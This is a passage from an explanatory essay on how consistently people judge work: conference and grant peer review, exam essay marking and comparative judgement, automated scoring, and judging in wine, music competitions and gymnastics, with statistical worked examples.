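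Cortes and Lawrence also concluded that about 50% of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective, a figure often quoted alongside the results of these experiments. They fitted the same three-part model as in the essay example to about 6,000 scores and found a variance of 1.28 for the paper's quality, 0.24 for the reviewer's severity and 1.27 for the residual. Setting severity aside, quality accounts for 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 50%. This figure describes a single reviewer's score, but Cortes and Lawrence treat it as a prediction of the correlation between two committees and note that it fits the 0.55 they observed. Lawrence makes the same comparison in a set of slides from 2024, *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*.

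A reliability of 0.50 for one reviewer is inconsistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the committees' average scores. If one reviewer had a reliability of 0.50, the average of three would have a reliability of 0.75, and the committees' averages should have correlated at 0.75. The observed 0.55 implies a reliability of about 0.29 for one reviewer, so a second committee would not reproduce roughly 70% of the variation in a reviewer's score.

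Huang suggests why a model fitted to ordinary reviews might overstate reviewers' consistency. Reviewers of the same paper read each other's reviews and revise their scores, and the model attributes the resulting agreement to the paper's quality. Huang fitted such a model to final scores from nine years of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, and attributed 38–58% of the variance to the papers. The model predicted that two committees of four would split on 21.9% of papers, but the NeurIPS committees split on 26.6% of the papers that reached a decision. The 2014 scores may have the same problem.

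The 2014 model is more useful for what it shows about severity, which accounts for only 9% of the variance. Severity also matters little in large-scale data on grants. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted all the scores in their Norwegian data to remove each reviewer's harshness or leniency, disagreement fell by about 1.5%. Such differences in severity, or level noise, are the easiest kind of noise to correct, but most of the disagreement among scientific reviewers is about particular papers.

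### Why agreement was worst at the top

The NeurIPS committees also chose a few papers for talks and for spotlights, which rank one step below talks. The first committee picked 29 papers and the second picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. More than half of the papers that one committee chose as spotlights were rejected by the other. The table shows what happens as the acceptance threshold changes, based on the area chairs' notes about which decisions they would be willing to change.

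| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would turn down | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| All except the weakest posters | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Actual decisions plus the best rejects | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

Much of the drop in agreement at the top is regression to the mean. A paper has to score 1.87 standard deviations above average to be in the top 3.1%, and the papers in that group average 2.26. These are usually good papers that also drew unusually friendly reviewers. With another committee, their expected score is 0.58 × 2.26, or 1.31, well below the 1.87 cutoff. If both committees had chosen papers by score alone, they would have agreed on about seven, for a kappa of 0.23.

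They agreed on three, for a kappa of 0.08. With numbers this small, the shortfall could be luck. Another explanation, from Beygelzimer and colleagues, is that the people choosing talks also considered how much a paper would interest a broad audience, which may be more a matter of taste than the scores are.

Grant reviewers also agree more about weak applications than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on which side of a hypothetical funding line an application fell for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. In Hesselberg and colleagues' data, reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge disagreed about 15% more than average, although the funders may have given them harder cases.

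### Conference reviewing since 2021

Nobody has repeated the duplicate-committee experiment since 2021, but ICLR publishes its reviews, which allow indirect estimates up to November 2026. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) uses the scores that reviewers gave before any discussion. It estimates that the correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell every year, from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for 2027. Over the same period, the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458.

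Reviewers of the same paper differed slightly less in 2025 than in 2023 (the variance of their scores fell from 2.27 to 2.05), so the scores up to 2025 do not support blaming overworked or careless reviewers. Differences between papers shrank proportionally more, with their variance falling from 0.73 to 0.49. Scores of 8, a clear accept, became rarer, and by 2025 six scores in ten were a 5 or a 6, the marks on either side of the acceptance line. Either the extra submissions were mostly middling or reviewers had become reluctant to give an 8, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

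Arbuzov and colleagues then simulated the conference, defining a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers have in common. A rerun with new reviewers would have kept 56% of the accepted papers in 2023 and 47% in 2027. A paper in the top tenth had a 13% chance of rejection in 2023 and a 25% chance in 2027. Most of the decline in the last year came from changes to the review process. ICLR switched from six possible scores to four, and the average paper had 3.1 reviews instead of 3.9, which left a fifth of the simulated papers tied at the acceptance threshold. Going back to 3.9 reviews would add about fifty working years of reviewers' time to the existing 188 and would recover less than half of the lost consistency.

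Huang found no clear trend in the consistency of ICLR's decisions between 2017 and 2025. This agrees with Arbuzov and colleagues, who found that final scores, which Huang used, did not become noisier over those years. They found the decline in consistency only in the scores that reviewers gave independently.

### Grant proposals and the narrow range of quality

Studies of American grant review report much less agreement. In Pier and colleagues' mock panels, 42 reviewers scored 25 proposals before they met, and their scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.084. (This statistic is related to kappa and the ICC, and works when each judge scores only some of the items. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.) Forscher and colleagues give a reliability of 0.2 for the average of three reviewers, which implies about 0.08 for one.

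The written comments were no more consistent. Forscher and colleagues counted nine kinds of words in each review, such as praise and terms about ability, and estimated that reaching a reliability of 0.5 would take at least 86 reviewers. Counting words is a crude method, since two reviewers can make the same criticism in different words.

The close match between the two studies is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both may have the same flaw. The NIH's public database lists only funded projects, so both teams had to ask successful applicants for their proposals. Some had been rejected at first, but the NIH eventually funded a version of every one. The proposals therefore covered a narrow range of quality, which can lower measured reliability, an effect statisticians call restriction of range.

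Of the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest differences between reviewers, an average of 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, but also the lowest single-reviewer reliability, at 0.18. Dam's applications all received similar scores, so even small disagreements were large compared with the differences between applications. Reviewers at the Norwegian Cancer Society differed more, by 0.66 points, but had a higher reliability of 0.29 because the applications' scores were more spread out.

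Restriction of range could explain a good part of why the American figures are low, but probably not all of it. In the earlier example, quality has a variance of 34 and noise a variance of 66. If a funder identified the best fifth of proposals without error, the variance in quality among the winners would be about 7, and one reviewer's reliability would fall from 0.34 to 0.10. But a real funder relies on reviewers' scores. If those scores had a reliability of 0.6, many weaker proposals would get through, the variance in quality would be about 18, and one reviewer's reliability would fall only to 0.21. Restriction of range therefore explains the most when peer review is already very good at finding the best proposals, which is the point in dispute.

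The NIH's own panels had also seen large differences among the proposals in Forscher and colleagues' study. On a scale where 1 is best, they gave an average of 1.9 to the half that succeeded on their first submission and 3.9 to the scored proposals in the other half. Those scores were noisy too, so the real gap was probably smaller than two points. But the new reviewers found few consistent differences of any size.

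The Norwegian records, which also include unsuccessful applications, suggest that 0.08 is too low for grant reviewing in general. A single review there had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, similar to the figures for the conferences. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application typically received raised the reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. Lower figures may still be relevant to a funder whose applicants are nearly all good, because its reviewers, like those in the study, have to distinguish between applications of similar quality.

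Reviewers agree much more under some arrangements. Bornmann and colleagues describe a trial in which a few paid experts each read every proposal in their subfield. An average of 4.3 readers together reached a reliability of 0.88, which is about 0.63 for one reader by the Spearman–Brown formula. But they were rating the researchers, and the NIH reviewers also agreed most about the applicant.

### What discussion does to agreement

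Funders and conferences usually have reviewers discuss their differences after scoring independently, and agreement then rises sharply. In Pier and colleagues' panels, the average alpha among the three reviewers assigned to a proposal rose from 0.09 before the meeting to 0.55 after it. With the other panel members' scores included, the average after the meeting was 0.67.

If discussion had brought reviewers closer to a proposal's real quality, separate panels should also have moved closer to each other, but they did not. For the proposals good enough to be discussed, the alpha between panels was about zero (−0.01) before discussion. Afterwards it was 0.10 for the reviewers' final scores and −0.05 for the whole panels' final scores. The alpha of 0.23 for the preliminary scores is not comparable with these figures because it covers all 25 proposals, including those that were never discussed.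 A comparison of the same 12 proposals before and after discussion suggests that panels moved further apart. The gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.7 points to 1.3, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

One proposal, given the pseudonym Molloy, shows how this can happen. In two of the panels, the three reviewers' preliminary scores averaged 3.0. In one, all three announced a final score of 4. The chair remarked that this was very favourable given the concerns they had raised, and another panel member agreed. One reviewer then changed her score to 5, and the other two immediately did the same. The other panel's final average was still 3.0, so each panel reached a consensus but the two ended two points apart.

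Pier and colleagues also cite a Finnish experiment in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications and discussion did not make the reviews more reliable. Discussion also made little difference in the much larger NeurIPS experiment, where the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after.

At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors replied and reviewers discussed the papers. Nearly all the score changes were increases, and the reviewers most likely to change a score were those who had rated the paper lower than their colleagues. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated this pattern of changes without adding any new information about the papers. Agreement still rose, to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. The actual discussions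 may have led to better selections than the simulated changes, since an author's reply can correct a reviewer's mistake, but the rise in agreement alone is not evidence of that.

Agreement within a committee can be a poor guide to whether another committee would make the same decision. At NeurIPS in 2021, two committees reviewed each of 882 papers. For 24 of those papers, the committees reached opposite decisions even though the members of each committee were unanimous.

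## How much does standardisation improve essay grading?

Journals and funders mostly let reviewers apply their own standards, but examination boards train essay markers to apply a common one and check that they keep to it. This process, called standardisation, is meant to stop a student's grade from depending on who marks the essay.

### Grading without instructions

*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) measured how people grade essays when nobody tells them what to look for. Fifty-three readers graded 300 essays by first-year college students. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. Every essay received at least five of the nine possible grades, and 94% received at least seven.

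That overstates the disagreement, because a group of 53 readers will include a few with extreme opinions of almost any paper. If the grades had a standard deviation of two, the readers would have given a typical paper about five different grades even with an excellent single-judge reliability of 0.8. The correlation between pairs of readers is more informative. Its median was 0.31, close to the 0.34 for journal reviewers.

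Diederich and colleagues then used factor analysis to find groups of readers whose grades tended to rise and fall together. More than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to one reader. The rest reflected substantial agreement about which papers were good, plus differences between five "schools of thought", which gave most weight to ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording respectively. The schools did not simply match the readers' professions, and readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another.

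With a correlation of 0.31 between readers, the average grade from 53 readers has a reliability of about 0.96, so a second group recruited in the same way would rank the papers almost identically. But that ranking combines the grades of readers with five different tastes, and a group with more readers who cared about mechanics would rank the papers differently.

### How an examination standardises its markers

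Large examinations cannot give every essay 53 readers. In December 1963, about 80,000 candidates for American colleges wrote a 20-minute essay for the College Board. *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (1964) reports that 145 readers graded the essays in a week, and that each candidate's score was the sum of two readings. Each reader averaged about 1,100 readings. At that speed, readers have to decide what counts as good writing before they start.

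England's GCSEs, taken at about 16, and A levels, taken at about 18, show how exam boards do this today. Senior examiners write a mark scheme, or rubric. For essays, it usually describes several levels of answer and gives a range of marks for each. A phrase such as "a well-developed argument" could fit very different essays, so trainers also use anchor scripts, which are real answers with agreed marks. *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), a guide from the exams regulator Ofqual, explains that examiners must mark a sample of real answers to the required standard before they can begin. Examiners have, on average, taught for 20 years and examined for 10.

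The checks continue during marking. Before marking begins, senior examiners choose some answers and agree on a "definitive" mark for each. The computer system slips these answers, called seeds, into examiners' work without identifying them. *Marking consistency metrics*, a 2018 report for Ofqual by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, puts the typical rate at about one answer in twenty. If an examiner's mark is too far from the definitive one, the board can pause their marking, retrain them and correct their earlier marks.

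Some boards also have two examiners separately mark a sample of longer answers. Under one rule, the candidate gets the higher mark unless the two differ by more than a set tolerance, which makes results slightly generous on average. Under another, the second marker is a senior examiner, whose mark stands. In many examinations, an extra reader settles large differences, which is called adjudication. Most boards that mark on screen also send different questions from the same script to different examiners, so one harsh marker affects only part of a candidate's total.

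Seeds can reveal an examiner who is too harsh or misreads the mark scheme, but not a mistake that the senior examiners made when they agreed on the definitive marks. Training everyone to match those marks would turn such a mistake into shared bias.

### How often candidates get the definitive grade

Rhead and colleagues used 16.4 million marks from summer 2017, nearly all of them for seeds, to estimate how often a candidate gets the grade that definitive marks would have produced. No candidate's answers served as seeds throughout an entire qualification, so they could not compare grades directly and instead measured how far examiners' marks for each question typically strayed from the definitive mark. They added up the variances to get the spread of errors in a candidate's total, then used a bell curve to calculate the chance that an error would push the total across a grade boundary.

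Suppose each grade is ten marks wide and the errors in the total have a standard deviation of four marks. A candidate whose definitive total is in the middle of a grade will get that grade 79% of the time, while a candidate one mark above the lower boundary will get it 59% of the time. The average across the whole grade is 68%.

The real results ranged from 96% for a mathematics qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature. Sherwood's 2019 blog post, *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, gives typical figures for several subjects, read off the report's chart. The table below shows three of them. Its last column applies the example's method in reverse to estimate roughly how wide a grade is compared with the errors in marking.

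| Subject | Chance of the definitive grade | Width of a grade, in standard deviations of marking error |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 96% | 20 |
| Economics | 74% | 3.1 |
| History | 56% | 1.7 |

If history examiners' errors were independent and averaged out to zero, having three examiners mark every script would make history grades as reliable as those in economics. Matching mathematics would take about 130 examiners per script. Wider grades would have the same effect on these percentages as more accurate marks, which is one reason the percentages are a poor measure of examiners' skill. When an exam bunches candidates together, its grades have to be narrow, so even small marking errors can change a candidate's grade.

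Large errors are rare. For every qualification, the chance of getting the definitive grade or one next to it was above 95%. Ofqual (2025) drew on this research when it told a member of Parliament that marking was "generally good across the system". Sherwood used the same research to argue that about a quarter of grades are wrong, which would mean some 200,000 A level grades a year. Both claims can be true, because a mark can be nearly right and still fall on the wrong side of a grade boundary.

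But Sherwood's word "wrong" is too strong, because it treats the senior examiners' mark as the truth. Rhead and colleagues note that more than one mark can be right for some answers, and that the definitive mark is occasionally a mistake. Sherwood also describes the study as a double-marking of whole exams, but an examiner replying to the post pointed out that the data came from seeds, which can be harder to mark than ordinary answers. The true figures are better than the published ones if boards chose unusually difficult seeds, and worse if examiners remembered seeds they had seen before. Sherwood's main complaint is still valid: a candidate near a boundary can get a different grade because a different person read the script.

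Schools can ask for a review of a mark they doubt. Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?* reports that reviewers found errors in 38.8% of the 513,045 exam components they checked after the summer 2025 exams. But schools chose which components to send, and Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* shows that GCSE review requests covered only 2.7% of component entries. The error rate among components that weren't reviewed is probably much lower.

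### Comparing standardised and unstandardised readers

The chance of getting a definitive grade cannot be compared directly with the correlation of 0.31 among untrained readers. Rhead and colleagues also collected studies that measured how often markers gave exactly the same mark. Agreement with a definitive mark was 65–75% for the Test of Written English, then the essay part of the TOEFL English test, and 59–63% in a study of essays scored on six levels. Across the studies of six-mark questions, 87–98% of marks were within one mark of each other. English examiners' rates were broadly similar and did not change between 2013 and 2017.

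Quadratic weighted kappa, the version of weighted kappa that squares the distance between marks, can put these rates on roughly the same scale as the 0.31:

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two marks for the same essay) / (average squared difference if the marks were paired at random)

Suppose two markers agree exactly on 60% of essays, differ by one mark on 35% and differ by two on 5%. The average squared difference is 0.35 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.55. If both markers have the same average and their marks have a standard deviation of 1.2, pairing their marks at random would give an average squared difference of 2 × 1.2² = 2.88, so the kappa is 1 − 0.55 / 2.88 = 0.81. If the essays are more alike and the standard deviation is 0.8, the same agreement gives a kappa of 0.57.

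Standardisation may therefore raise the reliability of one marker from about 0.3 to between 0.6 and 0.8, a large gain equivalent to averaging the marks of three to nine untrained readers. Training may not account for all of it, because exam questions are often narrower than the assignments that Diederich's readers graded. The figures also cover only the marking, and not how much a student's score depends on which essay topic they happened to get.

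### Choosing the better of two essays

Comparative judgement avoids mark schemes altogether. Judges see two scripts and choose the better one, then move on to another pair. They never assign a mark, so it doesn't matter whether they are harsh or lenient. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into a score for each script. If scripts A and B have scores a and b, the model gives

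probability that A beats B = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If two scripts have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises a script's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. A computer finds the scores that make the judges' choices most likely. Beating a strong script therefore raises a script's score more than beating a weak one, and judges don't need to see every pair.

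The usual measure of reliability compares the spread of the scores with the uncertainty in each one:

reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 0.8, the reliability is (4 − 0.8) / 4 = 0.8. Researchers can check this by randomly splitting the judges into two groups, fitting the model to each group's choices and correlating the two sets of scores. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons and concluded that the usual reliability measure is a reasonable stand-in for agreement between judges. They recommend aiming for 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7, and found that ten comparisons per script are generally enough. They cite earlier advice to use 10 to 14 comparisons per script for a reliability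 of 0.7 and 26 to 37 for 0.9. On that advice, reaching 0.9 with 100 scripts would take at least 1,300 decisions, since each decision involves two scripts.

Comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one provides little information, so some systems save effort through adaptive pairing, which uses earlier results to match essays that seem close in quality. Studies of adaptive systems have reported very high reliability, but *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that the usual reliability formula can give more than 0.8 even when the choices are random. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then paired with other lucky winners. It can then lose half its comparisons and keep its high score, because the model rates its opponents as strong. This spreads out the scores, and the formula counts the spread as real differences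 in quality.

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same problem with real English essays. Reported reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing, but 0.82 when judges compared every possible pair in a subset of the essays. In a separate study without adaptive pairing, the reported reliability was only 0.70, but the scores correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, including marks for a different essay by the same students.

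Even without adaptive pairing, most of the benefit of comparative judgement may come from something other than comparing essays. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), Benton and Gallacher used 150 GCSE essays that 17 examiners had also marked in the ordinary way. For each pair in a real comparative study, they looked up which essay a given examiner had marked higher, then fed these artificial choices into the model used for the real comparisons. The resulting scores predicted students' other English results about as well as the real comparisons did. Adjusting ordinary single marks for differences in how examiners used the scale removed almost half of comparative judgement's advantage over single marking.

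Comparative judgement works well, then, mainly because it collects many opinions of each essay and combines them sensibly. Collecting those opinions takes longer than marking. Judges needed 3.5 minutes per comparison, against an estimated 7 minutes to mark an essay. Since each comparison covers two essays, Benton and Gallacher calculate that judging an essay once is four times as fast as marking it. But each essay needed an average of 13.4 judgements, which took about 23 minutes, long enough to mark it three times.

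The Bradley–Terry model also places all scripts on a single scale from worst to best. If some judges prefer original ideas and others prefer clean grammar, no single scale describes both groups. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2021) warns that the usual formula can overstate reliability in this situation too. Comparative judgement removes differences in how severely judges mark, but not differences in what they value, such as those between Diederich's five schools.

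### Scoring essays by computer

Automated scoring has mostly been applied to essays of about 300 words, and it assesses the quality of the writing more than the content. Older systems measure features such as vocabulary and sentence length, and learn how to weight them from human-marked essays. Developers commonly report agreement between the program's scores and human marks as quadratic weighted kappa.

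A program can get a high kappa without judging the quality of an essay. Suppose the length of an essay correlates at 0.7 with examiners' marks. A program that only counted words, and adjusted its scores to have the same average and spread as the examiners', would get a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.7. Two trained examiners might agree with each other no more closely than that. But the program would stop working once students discovered that it counted words. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built the Babel Generator, which turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of long words. Commercial scoring programs gave its essays high marks.

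Language models can respond to an essay's content, so they are less likely to give gibberish a high mark, but they have other problems. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, notes that a language model may give the same answer different marks on different occasions, whereas the older programs always give it the same mark. A model trained on examiners' marks can also learn the examiners' biases. A model that is only given a prompt avoids this, but may have picked up other biases from the rest of its training data. Williamson cites studies in which the quality of AI marking varied between demographic groups.

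Williamson concludes that good agreement with human marks is not enough to show that AI marking is valid, and that the evidence so far does not support a general case for using it in important exams. Each qualification would need its own evidence. Ofqual forbids using AI as the only marker but supports research on using it to check human marking. A model that is no better than the examiners can still do this, provided it makes different mistakes, so that a disagreement between them is a good reason to look again.

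### What agreement can cost

The simplest way to make markers agree more is to set tasks that leave less room for judgment. Williamson notes that tasks giving students more freedom tend to be harder to mark consistently. If an exam board replaced a history essay with several short questions about causes and dates, far more candidates would get their definitive grades, but the exam would test a different skill. A rubric can have a similar, smaller effect. If it gives most of its marks for structure and grammar, readers who care about ideas have to mark against their own judgment. Agreement then rises because the board has picked one of the five schools, even though it hasn't shown that school to be right.

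*Measurement of Writing Ability at the College-Entrance Level* (Huddleston, 1952) compared essays with objective questions and paragraph-revision exercises, and could not show that any of them measured anything beyond general verbal ability. This was only weak evidence that American testers would lose little by replacing essays with objective tests, because noise in essay marks can easily hide a real difference between writing ability and verbal ability.

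An essay exam can measure writing ability better than a more reliable objective test. If an objective test has a reliability of 0.95, but the skill it measures correlates at only 0.7 with writing ability, its scores will correlate with writing ability at 0.7 × √0.95, or 0.68. Even perfect reliability would raise that only to 0.7. An essay exam with a reliability of just 0.6, measuring something that correlates at 0.95 with writing ability, would reach 0.95 × √0.6, or 0.74. Adding a second marker would raise the essay exam's correlation to 0.82.

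## How consistent are judges of wine, music and sport?

Exam boards often check whether two markers agree. They find it harder to check whether one marker would give the same essay the same mark twice, because people remember essays they have read. Wine competitions can easily test this kind of consistency by pouring one wine into three glasses, hiding them among thirty glasses and comparing the scores each judge gives them. Different tastes may explain why two judges disagree, but taste doesn't easily explain why one judge gives the same wine three different scores at one sitting.

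### The same wine three times

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested the consistency of 65 to 70 judges each year in California from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four experts tasted a flight of 30 wines that included three samples from the same bottle. About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the repeated wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave it scores ranging from bronze to gold. The typical judge also changed the medal, but by less.

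Staying within one medal group doesn't prove skill, since a judge who gives every wine a silver will always do so. A good test also checks whether the judge can tell different wines apart. In a study summarised by UC Davis, most of the judges scored consistently and gave different wines widely different scores. In the same study, 64% of the judges told red wines apart better than white ones.

Judges can also appear consistent by luck. If a judge chose at random between no award, bronze, silver and gold, all three glasses of the same wine would get the same result one time in sixteen. *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* proposes a test that accounts for this. Few judges at a major competition passed it, and many of those who failed had long experience in the wine industry.

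*Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (Ashton, 2012) reviewed studies of how well wine judges agree with themselves and with each other, and compared the results with those from six other fields, including medicine, clinical psychology and auditing. Wine judges did worse on both measures.

Measuring both kinds of agreement makes it possible to split the residual in the score model into pattern noise and occasion noise. In the essay example, quality had a variance of 34 and the residual had a variance of 50. Suppose that half of the residual is pattern noise and half is occasion noise, and that each judge scores every item, so that severity drops out:

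one judge on two occasions = (34 + 25) / (34 + 25 + 25) = 0.70

two different judges = 34 / (34 + 25 + 25) = 0.40

A self-consistency of 0.70 is therefore weak evidence of whether a second judge would agree. A competition can use it, though, to work out how much it could gain by asking the same judge to taste again. Unlimited repeat tastings would remove all the occasion noise and raise that judge's reliability to 34/59, or 0.58. Adding a second judge, with each tasting once, would raise reliability to the same level. The same calculation applies to an AI judge, which can also give the same work different scores on different runs.

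Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. Grant reviewers likewise agree more about weak applications than about strong ones.

### The draw at a piano competition

A music jury can't hear the same live performance twice, but a random playing order sometimes allows another test of its judgment. The Queen Elisabeth competition in Belgium attracts about 85 pianists every four years. The organisers draw the playing order at random before the first round and keep it for the final, where twelve pianists play, two each evening. If the jury responded only to the playing, a pianist's evening would not predict their rank.

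Ginsburgh and Weyers (2013), in *Nominees, winners, and losers*, give the results for the eleven piano competitions between 1952 and 1991:

| Final rank | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| 5–8 | 8 | 6 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 9–12 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Finalists in the Queen Elisabeth music competition tended to rank higher if they played later in the week. *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, a 1996 analysis by Flôres and Ginsburgh, found that 24% of the 66 finalists who played in the first half of the week finished in the top four, compared with 42% of those who played in the second half. Half of the pianists who played on the fifth day made the top four. The effect of the day was statistically significant, though weaker for violinists. Ginsburgh and Weyers also cite work by Glejser and Heyndels showing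 that the second pianist of the evening tends to rank higher than the first.

One possible cause is that jurors enter their marks each evening and can't change them later. A juror may mark a fine performance on Monday slightly lower to leave room for a better one on Friday. Gymnastics judges show a similar bias. According to *Judging the Judges* (2018), Plessner's experiments found that a gymnast gets better marks when performing last than when performing first.

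Ginsburgh and Weyers conclude that the piano finalists "seem to be randomly ranked", which goes too far. Playing in the first or second half of the week explains only about 4% of the variation in who reached the top four. The other 96% could be mostly talent or mostly noise, and the playing order cannot show which. The effect of order is also uncertain, because even if order made no difference, the top-four places would split between the two halves at least as unevenly as 16 to 28 about one time in twenty.

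Even a small error in the ranking can matter to a pianist, because the ranking affects careers. Highly ranked pianists do better afterwards, but they might have done so without the prize. Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used the draw to separate the effect of rank from that of ability. The draw has nothing to do with ability, so it gives some pianists a slightly better rank by luck. If those pianists also have better careers, the rank itself must have helped, unless a good slot helps in some other way, such as by attracting more critics. The working-paper version, *Does it Pay to do Well in Competitions?* (2001), reports that high scores increased later success.

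This makes winners' later success a poor test of the jury's judgment. A competition could cite its winners' careers as proof that it chose well, even though its prizes helped create those careers. Journals and funders have the same problem if they judge their choices by what the people they selected achieve next.

Since 1992 the jury has ranked only the top six finalists. Ginsburgh and Weyers would go further and name several equal winners. That would remove the arbitrary gap between first and second place, although the jury would still have to draw a line between winners and losers.

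### Judging musicians with the sound off

Jurors may also respond to things they don't think they are judging. In experiments published in 2013, Chia-Jung Tsay showed people six-second clips of the top three finalists from each of ten music competitions and asked them to pick the winner. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. *When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026) summarises the results. In one experiment, 106 people with little or no experience of classical music picked the winner 52.5% of the time from silent video but 25.5% of the time from sound alone. Thirty-five professional musicians did no better, with 46.6% from silent video and 20.5% from sound. With sound and picture together, both novices and professionals were close to chance. When Tsay reduced the silent videos to moving outlines, people still picked the winner 48.8% of the time.

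Most participants had expected sound to be more useful. In these experiments the "correct" answer was whoever the jury chose, so the results measure agreement with a jury. The juries, too, may have been swayed partly by how musicians looked when they played. Another possible explanation is that better players move differently, and six seconds of sound is too little to separate three excellent musicians.

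In *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018) repeated the test with nine of Tsay's ten sets of clips and then changed the clips.

| Experiment | Chance | Sound only | Silent video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay's clips, three finalists | 33.3% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 36.4% |
| New clips, winner and runner-up | 50% | 44.6% | 51.1% | 42.6% |
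| New clips, winner and a competitor eliminated earlier | 50% | 68.4% | 45.2% | 63.6% |

When the experiment was repeated with Tsay's clips, silent video still worked best, but it beat chance by only five points, compared with thirteen in the original. With new clips, the advantage disappeared. When the two players were further apart in quality, people could hear the difference but not see it. So whether sight beats sound seems to depend on how close the performers are in quality, and finalists are very close.

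The 2026 replication by Vogt and colleagues controlled the clips more carefully, using semi-finals from four violin competitions and matching the passage of music and the camera angle within each competition. The 104 participants picked the eventual winner 50.5% of the time from silent video, 35.1% from sound and 38.0% from both. Professional violinists and violists did better than non-players from sound alone, but only six professionals took part.

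Vogt and colleagues consider the effect established, but these experiments contain far more viewers than competitions. If all the viewers preferred the same style of movement and the jury didn't care about it, the viewers' favourite would still match the jury's winner by luck in at least two of four competitions 41% of the time, and in at least five of ten 21% of the time. Real viewers' tastes differ, so these are extreme cases, but solving the problem would take more competitions, not more viewers. Shared preferences could also explain why people who only heard Tsay's clips did worse than chance, which pure guessing can't. These listeners may have agreed on what sounded good and happened to prefer the losers.

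### Why gymnastics judges are more precise at the top

Gymnastics judges have a more technical job. For the execution score, they start from 10 and deduct points for faults such as bent knees or a step on landing. *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013-2016 Olympic Cycle* (2018) reports that judges score the best gymnasts more precisely than mediocre ones, which is the opposite of what Hodgson found for wine.

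The method of scoring offers a simple explanation. Suppose that each fault costs 0.1 points and that a judge independently notices 80% of them. If a routine has n faults, the judge's score will typically vary by

0.1 × √(n × 0.8 × 0.2)

That is 0.09 points for a routine with five faults and 0.18 for a routine with twenty. A nearly perfect routine has few faults for judges to miss. But judges can't identify a great wine just by finding no faults in it. They have to recognise something good, and they may not agree on what that is.

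Judges may still rank the best gymnasts no more reliably than the rest, because the best are also closer in quality, like the NIH proposals that had all won funding.

The pattern also affects how a federation should evaluate its judges. An error of 0.2 points is large on a nearly perfect routine but ordinary on a poor one, so comparing raw errors would be unfair to judges who saw weaker gymnasts. *Judging the Judges* criticises gymnastics' existing evaluation programme for using partly unsound mathematics. It also finds that some international judges are better than others, even though nearly all are well-trained former gymnasts. Novice judges look down at their scoring sheets more often and miss faults while doing so.

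### Judges from the same country

National bias, judges' tendency to favour athletes from their own country, is systematic, so researchers can detect it in the scores. The simplest method is to compare a judge's marks for a compatriot with the other judges' marks for the same performance, then check that the judge isn't equally generous to everyone. They have found it in gymnastics, figure skating, ski jumping, diving and dressage. In gymnastics, the 2018 study of national bias suggests that the bias is larger where judges' ordinary error is larger. If so, judges favour compatriots most where a few extra tenths are hardest to distinguish from an honest mistake.

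Comparing judges on the same panel can mislead if they react to each other. The same study describes research by the economist Eric Zitzewitz, who found that ski-jumping judges partly cancel out a colleague's favouritism, while figure-skating judges appear to trade votes. If two skating judges each inflate the marks of the other's skater, those marks look like independent support. Zitzewitz linked the difference to how each sport selects its judges. Ski jumping chose them centrally, but national federations chose the skating judges and may have preferred loyal ones.

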